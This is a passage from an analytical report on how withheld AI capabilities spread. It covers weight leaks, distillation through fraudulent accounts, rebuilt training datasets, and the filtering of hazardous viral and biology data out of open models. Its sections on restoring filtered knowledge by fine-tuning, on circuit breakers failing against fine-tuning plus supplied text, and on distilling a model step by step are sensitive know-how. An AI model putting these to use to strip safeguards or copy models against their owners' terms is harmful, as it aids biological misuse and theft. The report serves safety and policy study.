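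Still, this is a clearer benefit than anyone demonstrated for GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe had doubted that defenders could patch the weaknesses AI exploits, but Mythos Preview threatened software, and software developers can patch their code, so a few months' delay was worth more.

Published fixes also create a risk, because they show a capable attacker where the flaw was and remove the need to search for it. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but that gives little protection if an attacker can work from the code change alone. An open-weight model was already good enough for this kind of attack in 2026 without matching Mythos Preview.

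### When the file itself escapes

So far the delay has depended on how quickly other developers could build something as good. Weights can also lose their protection if somebody copies the file. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023, and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anybody download them.

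The restriction had lasted one week. Meta had used about a million processor hours to train the largest model, which would cost around $2 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1. People who followed the link got the model without paying for that training or needing Meta's data or skill. Meta could ask websites to remove copies but couldn't recall those already on private computers. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

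A leak makes the usual estimates of replication time irrelevant, because anyone who gets the weights doesn't need to replicate the model. The likelihood of a leak depends on how many people hold the weights, how well they guard them, and the resources of would-be thieves, which the research institute RAND has sorted into classes. Meta gave its approved researchers the weights of its model, while Anthropic's partners could only use Mythos Preview. A dishonest partner could misuse the model or share an account, but couldn't post the weights online. That makes Project Glasswing much safer against leaks than Meta's arrangement was, though thieves could still try to steal the weights from Anthropic or its cloud providers.

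### How distillation copies an ability

Distillation needs only access. The developer of a new model, the student, collects answers from a stronger one, the teacher, and trains the student to reproduce them:

1. Write a large number of questions in the subject the student should learn.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. Discard bad answers, for example by running any code or checking the final result.
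4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining pairs of questions and answers.

If *x* is a question and *y₁* to *yₙ* are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

*loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]*

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given everything before it. A token given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 90% adds 0.11. The student therefore learns most where it would have written something different.

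A developer with the teacher's weights can also see the probability the teacher gave to every other token. If the teacher gave two words similarly high probabilities, the student can learn that both were reasonable. Someone who receives only text sees only the word the teacher produced, and needs more answers to learn the same thing.

DeepSeek's own models show how well this can work. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same base model on R1's 800,000 examples. Fine-tuning also let DeepSeek avoid a long reinforcement learning run. A competitor with enough of a closed model's reasoning could hope to do the same.

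### The accusations of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers.

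Anthropic believed that MiniMax sought skills in programming and using software tools, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot allegedly sought similar skills, along with the ability to operate a computer. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to grade answers against a checklist. Grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so another model can learn from Claude's grades without copying its text.

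The totals are a poor measure of how much each company gained, because a few well-chosen examples can be more useful than many routine ones, and Anthropic couldn't see which answers the companies kept. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the examples it used to train its small R1 models, and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times as many as those R1 examples. Anthropic attributed the exchanges using network addresses, account records and information from other companies, which outsiders can't fully check.

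DeepSeek's earlier denial, in its paper on R1, concerns OpenAI's outputs and an older model, so it neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's account.

American developers took the dispute to the government. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share information about it with American companies. Such information may help developers recognise a campaign sooner, but it can't recover answers a competitor has already collected.

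### What distillation leaves behind

A student model can learn only from the teacher's visible output, so it learns less from a model like o1, whose reasoning is hidden. The student also needs a good base model, and it improves mostly in the subjects its developer asked the teacher about.

Gudibande and colleagues demonstrated the last problem in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned open models on answers from ChatGPT, and human raters judged about 70% of their outputs equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and other skills, the fine-tuned models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless the training examples had covered the task. They picked up ChatGPT's confident style much more easily than its knowledge. DeepSeek's later success is consistent with this, because DeepSeek trained its student models on hundreds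 of thousands of detailed solutions and tested them on similar problems.

The same limit may partly explain why the open models are weak at hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 did so much worse on exploits than the leading American models. A developer could copy a closed model's everyday programming but would get few examples of attacks if that model refused to write them. This explanation is plausible, but weaker training of any kind would produce the same result. GLM-5.3 also improved by practising security tasks in a controlled environment, which shows that a developer can build this ability without copying another model.

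Restricting access to Mythos Preview kept attackers from using the model and competitors from collecting its answers. Anthropic gave up some of the protection against competitors when it released Fable 5 to the public, but according to mythos.one, Fable 5 also routes suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8. If the filter works, a competitor trying to copy Fable 5 collects answers from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

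## Web-scale training sets rebuilt from their descriptions

Distillation copies a model through its answers, but a competitor can also collect the training data again. Outsiders did this for Meta's LLaMA and for OpenAI's GPT-2 and CLIP, which matches images with text. Each developer had described its data briefly but kept the collection private. The first public copies appeared seven weeks to about seven months later.

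Since most of the material came from the public web, the developers were mainly withholding their rules for choosing from it.

### WebText, from links on Reddit

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a collection it called WebText, and the GPT-2 paper describes how it was built in about a paragraph. OpenAI took the links from Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, votes for minus votes against) and extracted the text of the linked pages. It then removed duplicates, cleaned the text in ways it didn't specify, and took out Wikipedia, because many tests draw on it. About 8 million documents remained, or 40 gigabytes of text.

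The karma rule gave OpenAI a ready-made quality filter, because Reddit's users had already picked out pages they thought worth reading. The rule was also easy to copy, since Reddit's posts were public and an outsider only had to know the threshold.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two students who replicated GPT-2, dropped pages that weren't in English, pages that closely resembled another page, and pages shorter than 128 tokens. Their collection, OpenWebText, came to 38 gigabytes from about 8 million documents. It can't exactly match WebText, since the students used different cleaning rules and some pages must have changed or disappeared before they downloaded them. Still, the replica they trained on it came close to GPT-2, and collecting the text took only part of the 27 weeks between GPT-2's announcement and the replica's release.

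Later projects treated OpenWebText as a standard of good writing. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an open collection of web pages, each with dozens of quality scores. One score is high if the page's words and word pairs are more typical of OpenWebText than of the page's own source. OpenAI's choice of pages has thus influenced collections whose builders never saw WebText.

### What OpenAI disclosed about CLIP's data

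CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training brings the two lists closer together if the image and text belong together, and pushes them apart if they don't. If *u* is the image's list and *v* the text's, the measure of closeness is

*cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)*

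which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the most similar. It can do this for categories that nobody trained it to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, CLIP raised the best zero-shot accuracy from 11.5% to 76.2%.

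OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it. The closest public collection had 100 million images and videos, and according to the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, OpenAI had used only 15 million of them to train a CLIP model on public data.

OpenAI's paper describes how the company chose its pairs. OpenAI searched "a variety of publicly available sources" for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. It took the queries from Wikipedia and from WordNet, a database of English words. The paper doesn't name the sources, give the number of pairs OpenAI searched, or state all the thresholds it used to choose the queries.

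### LAION's shortcut

LAION, a volunteer organisation, did not try to follow that recipe. It built its collections in three steps:

1. Search Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for images with alt text. This is the description a web page supplies for people who can't see the image.
2. Download the images, and discard tiny ones and those with fewer than five characters of text.
3. Run each remaining pair through OpenAI's released CLIP model, and discard it if the similarity is too low.

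The third step removed most of the pairs. For the first collection, LAION-400M, the volunteers set the cut-off at 0.3 after looking at examples. For the second, LAION-5B, they used 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for everything else. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) report in *LAION-5B* that these two cut-offs reduced 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion.

The CLIP weights that OpenAI published thus helped outsiders replace the training data it withheld. CLIP had learned from OpenAI's private pairs to judge how well an image and a text match, and anyone with the weights could use it to judge new pairs. Schuhmann and colleagues thank OpenAI for releasing the models, "which allowed us to filter the LAION datasets". *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues at Meta, 2023) calls the filtering a form of distillation, because it passes on information from OpenAI's pairs. Several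 later developers of similar models, including some with larger collections than OpenAI's, released neither the data nor the weights, so outsiders couldn't use those models to filter new pairs.

In a study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier calls this process a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of tools, datasets or smaller models helps outsiders obtain the model a developer has withheld. He concludes that a developer who wants to slow others down has to consider these related releases as well as the main one. CLIP's weights, for example, helped produce a dataset that others used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

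The filter also passes on CLIP's mistakes. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how OpenAI's model selects the pairs and a new CLIP model then trains on them. If the first model wrongly rejects most pictures of some kind, the new model gets few examples of them. LAION used a small version of CLIP because OpenAI hadn't released the larger ones when the work began. Schuhmann and colleagues suspect that a larger version would have made fewer errors.

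### How long LAION took, and how good the copy was

Schuhmann announced the first collection in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (2021) on 20 August 2021, about seven months after CLIP. *LAION-400M* (2021), a paper that followed in November, describes the work as a community effort. LAION released the much larger LAION-5B at the end of March 2022, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023).

Downloading probably took much of the time between the two releases. LAION rented about 300 very small cloud machines, each of which could process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. Together they could process roughly 290 to 430 million links a day, so 50 billion would take four to six months.

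To test the data, LAION and its partners trained CLIP models of several sizes with OpenAI's settings. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

| Model | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | LAION's 400 million | LAION's 2.3 billion English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-B/32) | 63.3% | 62.9% | 65.7% |
| Medium (ViT-B/16) | 68.3% | 67.0% | not reported |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | 75.6% | 72.8% | 75.2% |

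With the same number of pairs, the small model was almost as good as OpenAI's, but the gap was wider for larger models. Training the large model on almost six times as many pairs nearly closed the gap. LAION's volunteers could therefore make up for the lower quality of their pairs by collecting more of them, which was easy because the web contains far more pairs than anyone needs.

ImageNet scores may make the copy look closer to the original than it is. On ObjectNet, the large model trained on LAION-400M scored 59.9% and OpenAI's scored 69.0%. Paid volunteers took the ObjectNet photographs in their own homes, so those pictures are unlikely to be in Common Crawl, whereas some ImageNet pictures may be. But overlap with the training data is probably not the whole explanation, because the two small models scored almost the same on ObjectNet too.

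Volunteers could assemble the data, but they couldn't have tested it at this scale by themselves, because the training runs used between 128 and 400 high-end Nvidia processors on a German supercomputer.

### MetaCLIP and the selection rule

Xu and colleagues wanted to rebuild OpenAI's actual method, without using CLIP's weights. They began with the list of 500,000 queries, for which OpenAI had given four ingredients:

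| Ingredient | Queries | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet entries | 86,654 | All of them, as OpenAI stated |
| Single words in Wikipedia | 251,465 | At least 100 occurrences, as OpenAI stated |
| Pairs of words in Wikipedia | 100,646 | Estimated |
| Titles of Wikipedia articles | 61,235 | Estimated |

OpenAI had said only that the words in each pair should occur together unusually often and that the articles should be above "a certain search volume". But it had published the total number of queries, so once Xu and colleagues had rebuilt the first two ingredients, they knew that the last two had to supply the remaining 161,881. They allotted about 100,000 to word pairs and the rest to article titles. They couldn't find search figures for each article, so they counted page views on 26 randomly chosen days.

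They then searched Common Crawl for image texts that contained at least one query. This gave them 1.6 billion image-text pairs, each matching 3.5 queries on average. The matches were spread unevenly across the queries. "Of" matched 120 million times and "photo" 54 million, while 114,000 queries had no matches. About 3% of the queries had more than 20,000 matches each, and together they accounted for roughly 95% of all matches.

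OpenAI's limit of 20,000 pairs per query corrects this imbalance. In Meta's version, a query with *n* matches selects each of its pairs with probability *p* = 20,000 ÷ *n*, or 1 if *n* is 20,000 or less. A pair stays in the collection if any of its queries selects it, so for a pair with *k* queries

*chance of keeping the pair = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)*

A text that matches only "photo" and "of" has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of staying. If it also names a rare orchid with fewer than 20,000 matches, it always stays. The limit removes most of the vague texts and keeps nearly all those about unusual subjects, without checking whether the text fits the picture.

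Xu and colleagues trained the same small model on different selections, for the same number of steps each time, to find out how much each part of the rule mattered.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Unselected pairs from the web | 54.1% |
| English text only | 57.4% |
| Text containing a query | 60.8% |
| Text containing a query, with the limit of 20,000 | 65.5% |
| OpenAI's original pairs | 63.4% |

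The limit contributed more than either of the earlier steps. Without it, training on all 1.6 billion matching pairs, four times as much data, produced a worse model, which scored 61.9%. The exact value of the limit mattered much less. Limits of 15,000 and 35,000 gave 65.5% and 65.4%, though both did slightly worse on average across 26 tasks. An outsider who knew that OpenAI had balanced its data, but not what limit it used, could therefore have guessed the limit badly and still trained a model almost as good.

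Meta's data also produced better medium and large models than OpenAI's. Meta's medium model scored 70.8%, compared with 68.3% for OpenAI's, and its large model scored 76.2%, compared with 75.5%. With 2.5 billion pairs and no extra training, Meta's large model reached 79.2%.

These results show that MetaCLIP is a good equivalent of OpenAI's collection, but they don't prove that it is a faithful copy. OpenAI's large model was still much better than MetaCLIP's at reading handwritten digits (76.4% against 61.7%) and recognising facial expressions (56.9% against 46.5%). OpenAI's unknown sources may have contained more such pictures.

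The choice of source can matter even when the rule is known. Xu and colleagues also applied their method to a public pool of 12.8 billion pairs from DataComp, a competition in filtering image data. A billion pairs from that pool gave slightly worse results than 400 million from their own. They suspected that DataComp's software had collected only image addresses beginning with "http", which excludes the shortened addresses many good websites use. A developer would be very unlikely to mention such a detail when describing its data.

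MetaCLIP appeared in September 2023, 32 months after CLIP. The delay is a poor measure of how hard it was to reconstruct OpenAI's selection rule, because LAION's collection had been available for two years and researchers who just wanted a usable dataset had little reason to investigate the rule. Meta published the code and the number of matches for each query, so other groups can run the selection on their own data.

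### LLaMA's mixture and RedPajama

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 without publishing any of the model's training text. It described the text in about one paragraph for each of seven sources: Common Crawl, C4 (an older, cleaned selection from Common Crawl), the code-sharing site GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

Together AI, a company that rents out computing power, built an open version called RedPajama with several universities and other groups. They released it in April, about seven weeks after Meta's announcement. It contained 1.2 trillion tokens, 878 billion of them from Common Crawl.

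Weber and colleagues list the points on which Meta's description left them guessing:

| Source | What the description left open | RedPajama's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Which five snapshots of the web Meta used | One from each year from 2019 to 2023 |
| Common Crawl | How Meta's quality filter worked | A new filter trained on 300,000 pages that Wikipedia cites |
| Common Crawl | How good a page had to be | A cut-off that gave about the same amount of text as Meta's |
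| GitHub | How Meta recognised poor code | Rules on line length, file type and the share of letters and digits |
| Wikipedia | Which copy Meta used | The one from March 2023 |
| Books | How Meta removed duplicates | A standard method for finding near-identical texts |

Outsiders also used a published total to set the unpublished cut-off for Common Crawl. Meta had given the size of its selection, so the RedPajama team adjusted its filter until about the same amount of text remained. The selections could still differ, because two filters can accept equal amounts of text from different pages. RedPajama's snapshots also included newer pages than LLaMA's training data, since Meta's snapshots dated from 2017 to 2020.

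To test the copy, the team trained a model with 7 billion weights, the size of the smallest LLaMA. It averaged 43.1% on HELM, a collection of language tests, compared with 47.2% for LLaMA. On a second set of eight tests, the two averages were practically identical, at 68.8%. An oddly low score on one set of easy science questions pulled LLaMA's average down: it scored 52.5%, compared with 69.2% for the RedPajama model. Without that test, the RedPajama model would have trailed by about 2.4 points.

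Weber and colleagues think both their hardware and their guesses about the data contributed to the gap. They trained on a supercomputer whose older processors didn't support the number format that developers normally use for stable training, so they had to use a less suitable format and a lower learning rate than Meta. They didn't train a second model to separate the two causes, and nobody outside Meta could train one on the original text with the same equipment.

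Other developers soon used the copy. Weber and colleagues name models from Apple, Salesforce, Snowflake and the Allen Institute for AI that drew on RedPajama data, and another group published a cleaned version without the duplicates. For its second version, the RedPajama team published over 100 trillion tokens of mostly unfiltered web text, with 46 quality measures for filtering it, instead of reproducing another developer's dataset. Each developer therefore had to find its own rule for selecting text, which requires training many models on different mixtures and comparing the results. If a developer keeps its mixture private, competitors have to run those experiments themselves, even if they already have all the text.

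### What came with the pages

Anyone who collects billions of web pages also collects material that nobody should publish. LAION checked for illegal images before releasing its data, but only with automatic filters, because 5.85 billion pictures were too many for volunteers to review. It left most pornographic and other offensive material in place with a warning label so that researchers could study it, and advised against using the collection in products.

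The filters missed some links to images of child sexual abuse, which David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding in LAION-5B on 19 December 2023. LAION withdrew the collection and later reissued it as Re-LAION-5B, with additional safety fixes. LAION-5B consists of links and text, so LAION had not stored the abuse images itself, but anyone who downloaded the collection's images in bulk could have received them. The withdrawal couldn't affect copies of the list that people already had, or models they had already trained on it.

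LAION argues that openness is still the safest approach because anyone can inspect an open dataset. The case partly supports this argument. Researchers criticised LAION-400M for pornography and offensive stereotypes soon after its release, and LAION improved its labelling for the next version. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was public, whereas outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's 400 million pairs contain similar images. But publication also gave the links to anyone who wanted them, which a private collection would not have done.

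The teams that rebuilt these datasets also took on legal risk. Meta had trained LLaMA partly on Books3, a collection of books. RedPajama initially included Books3 but later removed it over copyright, so the current public version is less complete than the first release, although books made up only about 2% of RedPajama. A company that trains on the same books in private also risks lawsuits, but it doesn't distribute the books to others.

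### Where a description doesn't help

All three rebuilds depended on sources that anyone could reach, but Google's JFT collections did not. Google trained image models on JFT-300M and the later JFT-3B, named for their hundreds of millions and billions of images, and described both in papers but never released them. Schuhmann and colleagues note that Google used JFT-3B to rewrite 5 billion of the 6.6 billion captions for an image model called BASIC as lists of the objects in each picture. An outsider who read about this would still need billions of labelled images to do the same. LAION and MetaCLIP offer another way to train strong image models, but neither is a copy of JFT.

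Private data can still help outsiders indirectly, as OpenAI's did. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes a filter, called a Data Filtering Network, trained on 357 million human-checked image-text pairs from an internal dataset. Other researchers could still use the data it selected from a public pool, as *HQ-CLIP* (2025) did.

Another obstacle is that only the company that runs a service has all the records of what its users do. The search volumes behind CLIP's queries are a small example, and Xu and colleagues used page views instead. A larger example is Instagram-1B, an internal collection that Schuhmann and colleagues list beside JFT. A rival can read how its developers used Instagram's pictures, but it doesn't run the service that holds them.

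Some sources that were open when a developer used them have since closed. Reddit began charging for large-scale access to its posts in 2023, blocked most unpaid crawlers in 2024, and has sold licences to Google and OpenAI. Students who wanted to repeat the WebText recipe on links posted this year would need such a licence or Reddit's permission, though they could download OpenWebText if older links were enough. Closing a source protects new material much better than old material, because earlier copies survive, including those in archives such as Common Crawl, which has been saving web pages since 2008.

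Datasets published as lists of links shrink as the linked files go offline. *HQ-CLIP* started from a public list of 19.2 million image-text pairs. Its small training set was a tenth of the pairs it had, or 1.47 million. This suggests that it had only about 14.7 million pairs and that nearly a quarter of the list was missing, most likely because the images were no longer online. LAION's collections are also lists of links, so they shrink in the same way, and a group that starts today gets less than one that started in 2022.

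The final stages of training use data that was never on the web, such as answers written by people or generated by a stronger model. Outsiders have often succeeded without the original data. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team, for example, used its own mathematics problems in place of DeepSeek's. RedPajama's developers fine-tuned their 7-billion-weight model on two public collections of written tasks. The model had scored below the original LLaMA before fine-tuning, but afterwards it averaged 49.2% on HELM, two points above LLaMA. The comparison favours RedPajama's model because LLaMA had no such fine-tuning.

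Generated data can also improve a public collection. *HQ-CLIP* rewrote the captions of web images using models that process both images and text, and left the images unchanged. This requires a good model and enough computing power to run it on every image, but no access to private captions.

Whether open projects can replace withheld data therefore depends on the kind of data. For general text and images, they have had workable substitutes for years. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that OpenAI has still not released CLIP's image-text pairs and that most groups rebuilding the model use open collections instead, usually LAION's. In biology, OpenFold could rebuild AlphaFold 3's training data only at great expense, and the drug companies' protein structures are still private.

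### When withholding data delays anyone

Withholding training data gains a developer no time if a suitable public collection already exists. A company that trained a model in 2026 on a mixture like LLaMA's could keep every page secret, and a competitor could still start the same day with RedPajama. Cottier recommended in 2022 that developers avoid publishing large new datasets and offer controlled access instead. That might have slowed outsiders then, but it wouldn't remove the collections they have published since. Withholding data also causes no delay if another part of the project takes competitors longer, as with GPT-3, where Meta and EleutherAI needed far more money for computing than for text.

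Withholding a training set delays a copy by weeks if the description names public sources and gives their sizes, and a funded team wants to rebuild it. RedPajama, which took seven weeks, is the clearest case. The delay grows to months if the rebuilders have to download billions of files or have little money, as LAION's volunteers did. A richer group could shorten the download by renting more machines, and a developer can unintentionally help rebuilders by releasing weights that they can use to filter the data.

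Withholding data delays outsiders for years only if they can't lawfully collect it or can't afford to make it. Such data might be customer records, laboratory measurements or a licensed archive. Even then, the protection lasts only until someone finds different data that works as well. OpenAI has kept its 400 million pairs private for more than five years, but Meta's researchers had trained better models without them by September 2023.

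## Open models trained without hazardous data

Some developers publish a model's paper, code and weights but leave some available data out of its training, because a model that learned from that data might help someone cause harm. They want the model to be bad at a few dangerous tasks and to stay bad at them after other people modify it. They aren't protecting a lead over competitors, since anyone can download the finished model.

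### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, released in 2025. It learns to predict the next letter of a genetic sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to the institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, Evo 2 was trained on over 9.3 trillion letters, and the institute shared the training data, code and weights.

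A model like this can estimate the effect of a mutation without any special training. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a mutation that makes a sequence much less probable under the model is more likely to do damage.

The same skill could help someone make a virus more dangerous. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues therefore left every virus that infects eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, including humans, other animals and plants) out of the training data. They kept viruses that infect bacteria.

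Brixi and colleagues checked the effect of the exclusion in three ways. Evo 2 predicted the sequences of the excluded viruses poorly, with high perplexity. Its estimates of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses had no correlation with laboratory measurements, although its estimates for human and bacterial proteins were about as good as those of leading protein models. Its output was effectively random when the team tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses. They also warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

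### What further training restored

By November 2025 two groups had tested that warning on the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) trained the model further on viruses of the excluded kind. It quickly became better at predicting the sequences of close relatives of those viruses, but improved little or not at all on more distant groups. On the mutation test, its correlation with experiments rose from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is still weak, but much closer to the results of models trained on unfiltered data.

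*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) also reports a partial recovery. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. After further training, Evo 2's perplexity on held-out human viruses fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version trained on viruses of bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between the two versions wasn't statistically significant. In a test of predicting which mutations matter in an unfamiliar virus, the retrained model scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. An existing purpose-built tool scored 0.8, so an outsider who wanted such predictions would have done better to use that.

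Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretches of DNA the model could read, which may have weakened it. They also didn't test whether it could write viral sequences. Their result is therefore a poor guide to how much a capable group could recover.

Neither group could say how good Evo 2 would have been without the exclusion, because nobody had trained that version. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for proteins in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, training the same kind of model from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

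Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on others. The loss on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much for other proteins.

Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, the one the unfiltered models handled best, where the models had the most ability to lose. In the mutation test, this was the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering had made the largest model worse.

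Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This took less than $80 of rented processor time, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But if it kept rising in proportion to size, retraining a protein model with 40 billion weights, the size of the largest Evo 2, would cost only about $1,000.

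These experiments measure general skill with viral proteins. No accepted test yet shows how much that skill would help someone cause harm. Both Maiwald's group and Black's treated their findings as a possible information hazard. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights, the removed data and the code for the further training. Black and colleagues left some methods out of their paper and shared code only on request.

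### Deep Ignorance

A language model can learn hazardous biology from ordinary scientific writing, which is harder to separate from the rest of its training data than a labelled set of viral genomes. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a project of EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, built a filter for such text with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which another language model had drawn up from about 24,000 papers on sensitive topics. It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, which are more than nine-tenths of the total.
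2. A small language model, fine-tuned on examples labelled by experts and by another model, reads the remaining documents. It gives each one a score, and the program removes those that score above a threshold.

The first stage takes little computing power, but it also flags harmless documents, since a word like "pathogen" appears in harmless medical writing too. The second stage clears some of these documents. Because it checks so few, it used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

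O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used both stages in the final phase and removed about 5% of the documents there.

The team measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts had written as harmless stand-ins for dangerous information. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, where random guessing would score 25%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a second version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They did about as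 well as the unfiltered model on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about the same topics. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the best of the later safeguards but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A likely reason is that later training mostly hides information that is still in the model, so a little more training can uncover it, while a filtered model has to learn the information from the beginning.

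The filtered models could still use hazardous information that somebody gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of research papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Someone could therefore connect such a model to a search engine instead of training it further. The team points out that a person with the same search engine could read the papers without the model's help. This is a fair reply for simple facts, but less so for material that a non-expert could find but not understand.

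Circuit breaking, a technique applied after the main training to disrupt a model's processing of chosen topics, stopped models from using the supplied summaries. It worked well with the filter, but every combination the team tested failed against further training and supplied text used together.

Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. When other researchers removed toxic writing from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can block precise knowledge, which a model has to get from a few documents, but not a general tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

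The experiment is small by current standards. The models weren't competitive with others of their size, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original hazard test, so even that model had only modest hazardous knowledge.

### The price of the missing data

To undo a filter, an outsider needs the missing data and enough computing to train on it. The computing is cheap in both of these cases. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run as long as those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and treat that much training as enough to recover what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 can run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

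O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the real obstacle. The researchers who made the hazard questions and the accompanying collection of papers reported spending over $200,000 on them. A comparable collection might cost an outsider tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the price of the training, and require a good deal of expert work. Dangerous material would probably be harder to gather than these harmless stand-ins. But nobody has measured how good such a collection has to be, and training on a quick, careless one might restore much of the knowledge.

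A developer who filters hazardous text out of training data ends up with a collection of that text. Releasing the collection would save an outsider the search, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. This may be why O'Brien and colleagues published their models but not the documents they had filtered out.

The data missing from the biological models is much easier to get. Black and colleagues used publicly available viral sequences, and Maiwald and colleagues took all of theirs from public sources. Biologists had already collected and labelled the viral data for their own research. Leaving it out of Evo 2 therefore protects against people who use the model as released, but is only a small obstacle to those who can train it further.

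Filtering also loses most of its value if an equally good unfiltered model is available, because an outsider can download that model instead of restoring the missing knowledge to the filtered one.

### Proposals to restrict the data

If the protection depends on the data being hard to get, governments could try to make it harder to get. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes that governments, research funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. The proposal would sort datasets into five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, by how much each dataset could add to a dangerous ability in an AI model. Each level would add controls to those of the level below. The article recommends that almost all biological data remain open and that governments reassess the restrictions regularly.

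*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who contributed to the paper, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". She also said that developers who leave out viral data are making their best guess, because there is no expert guidance on which data poses a meaningful risk.

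Other proposals would restrict access to the models instead. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would match the checks on users to the risk of each tool. *Know your scientist* borrows from banks' rules against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their members, and whoever hosts a tool would watch for suspicious patterns of use. Such checks can't cover a model people have already downloaded, so for open-weight models the training data is one of the few things left to control.

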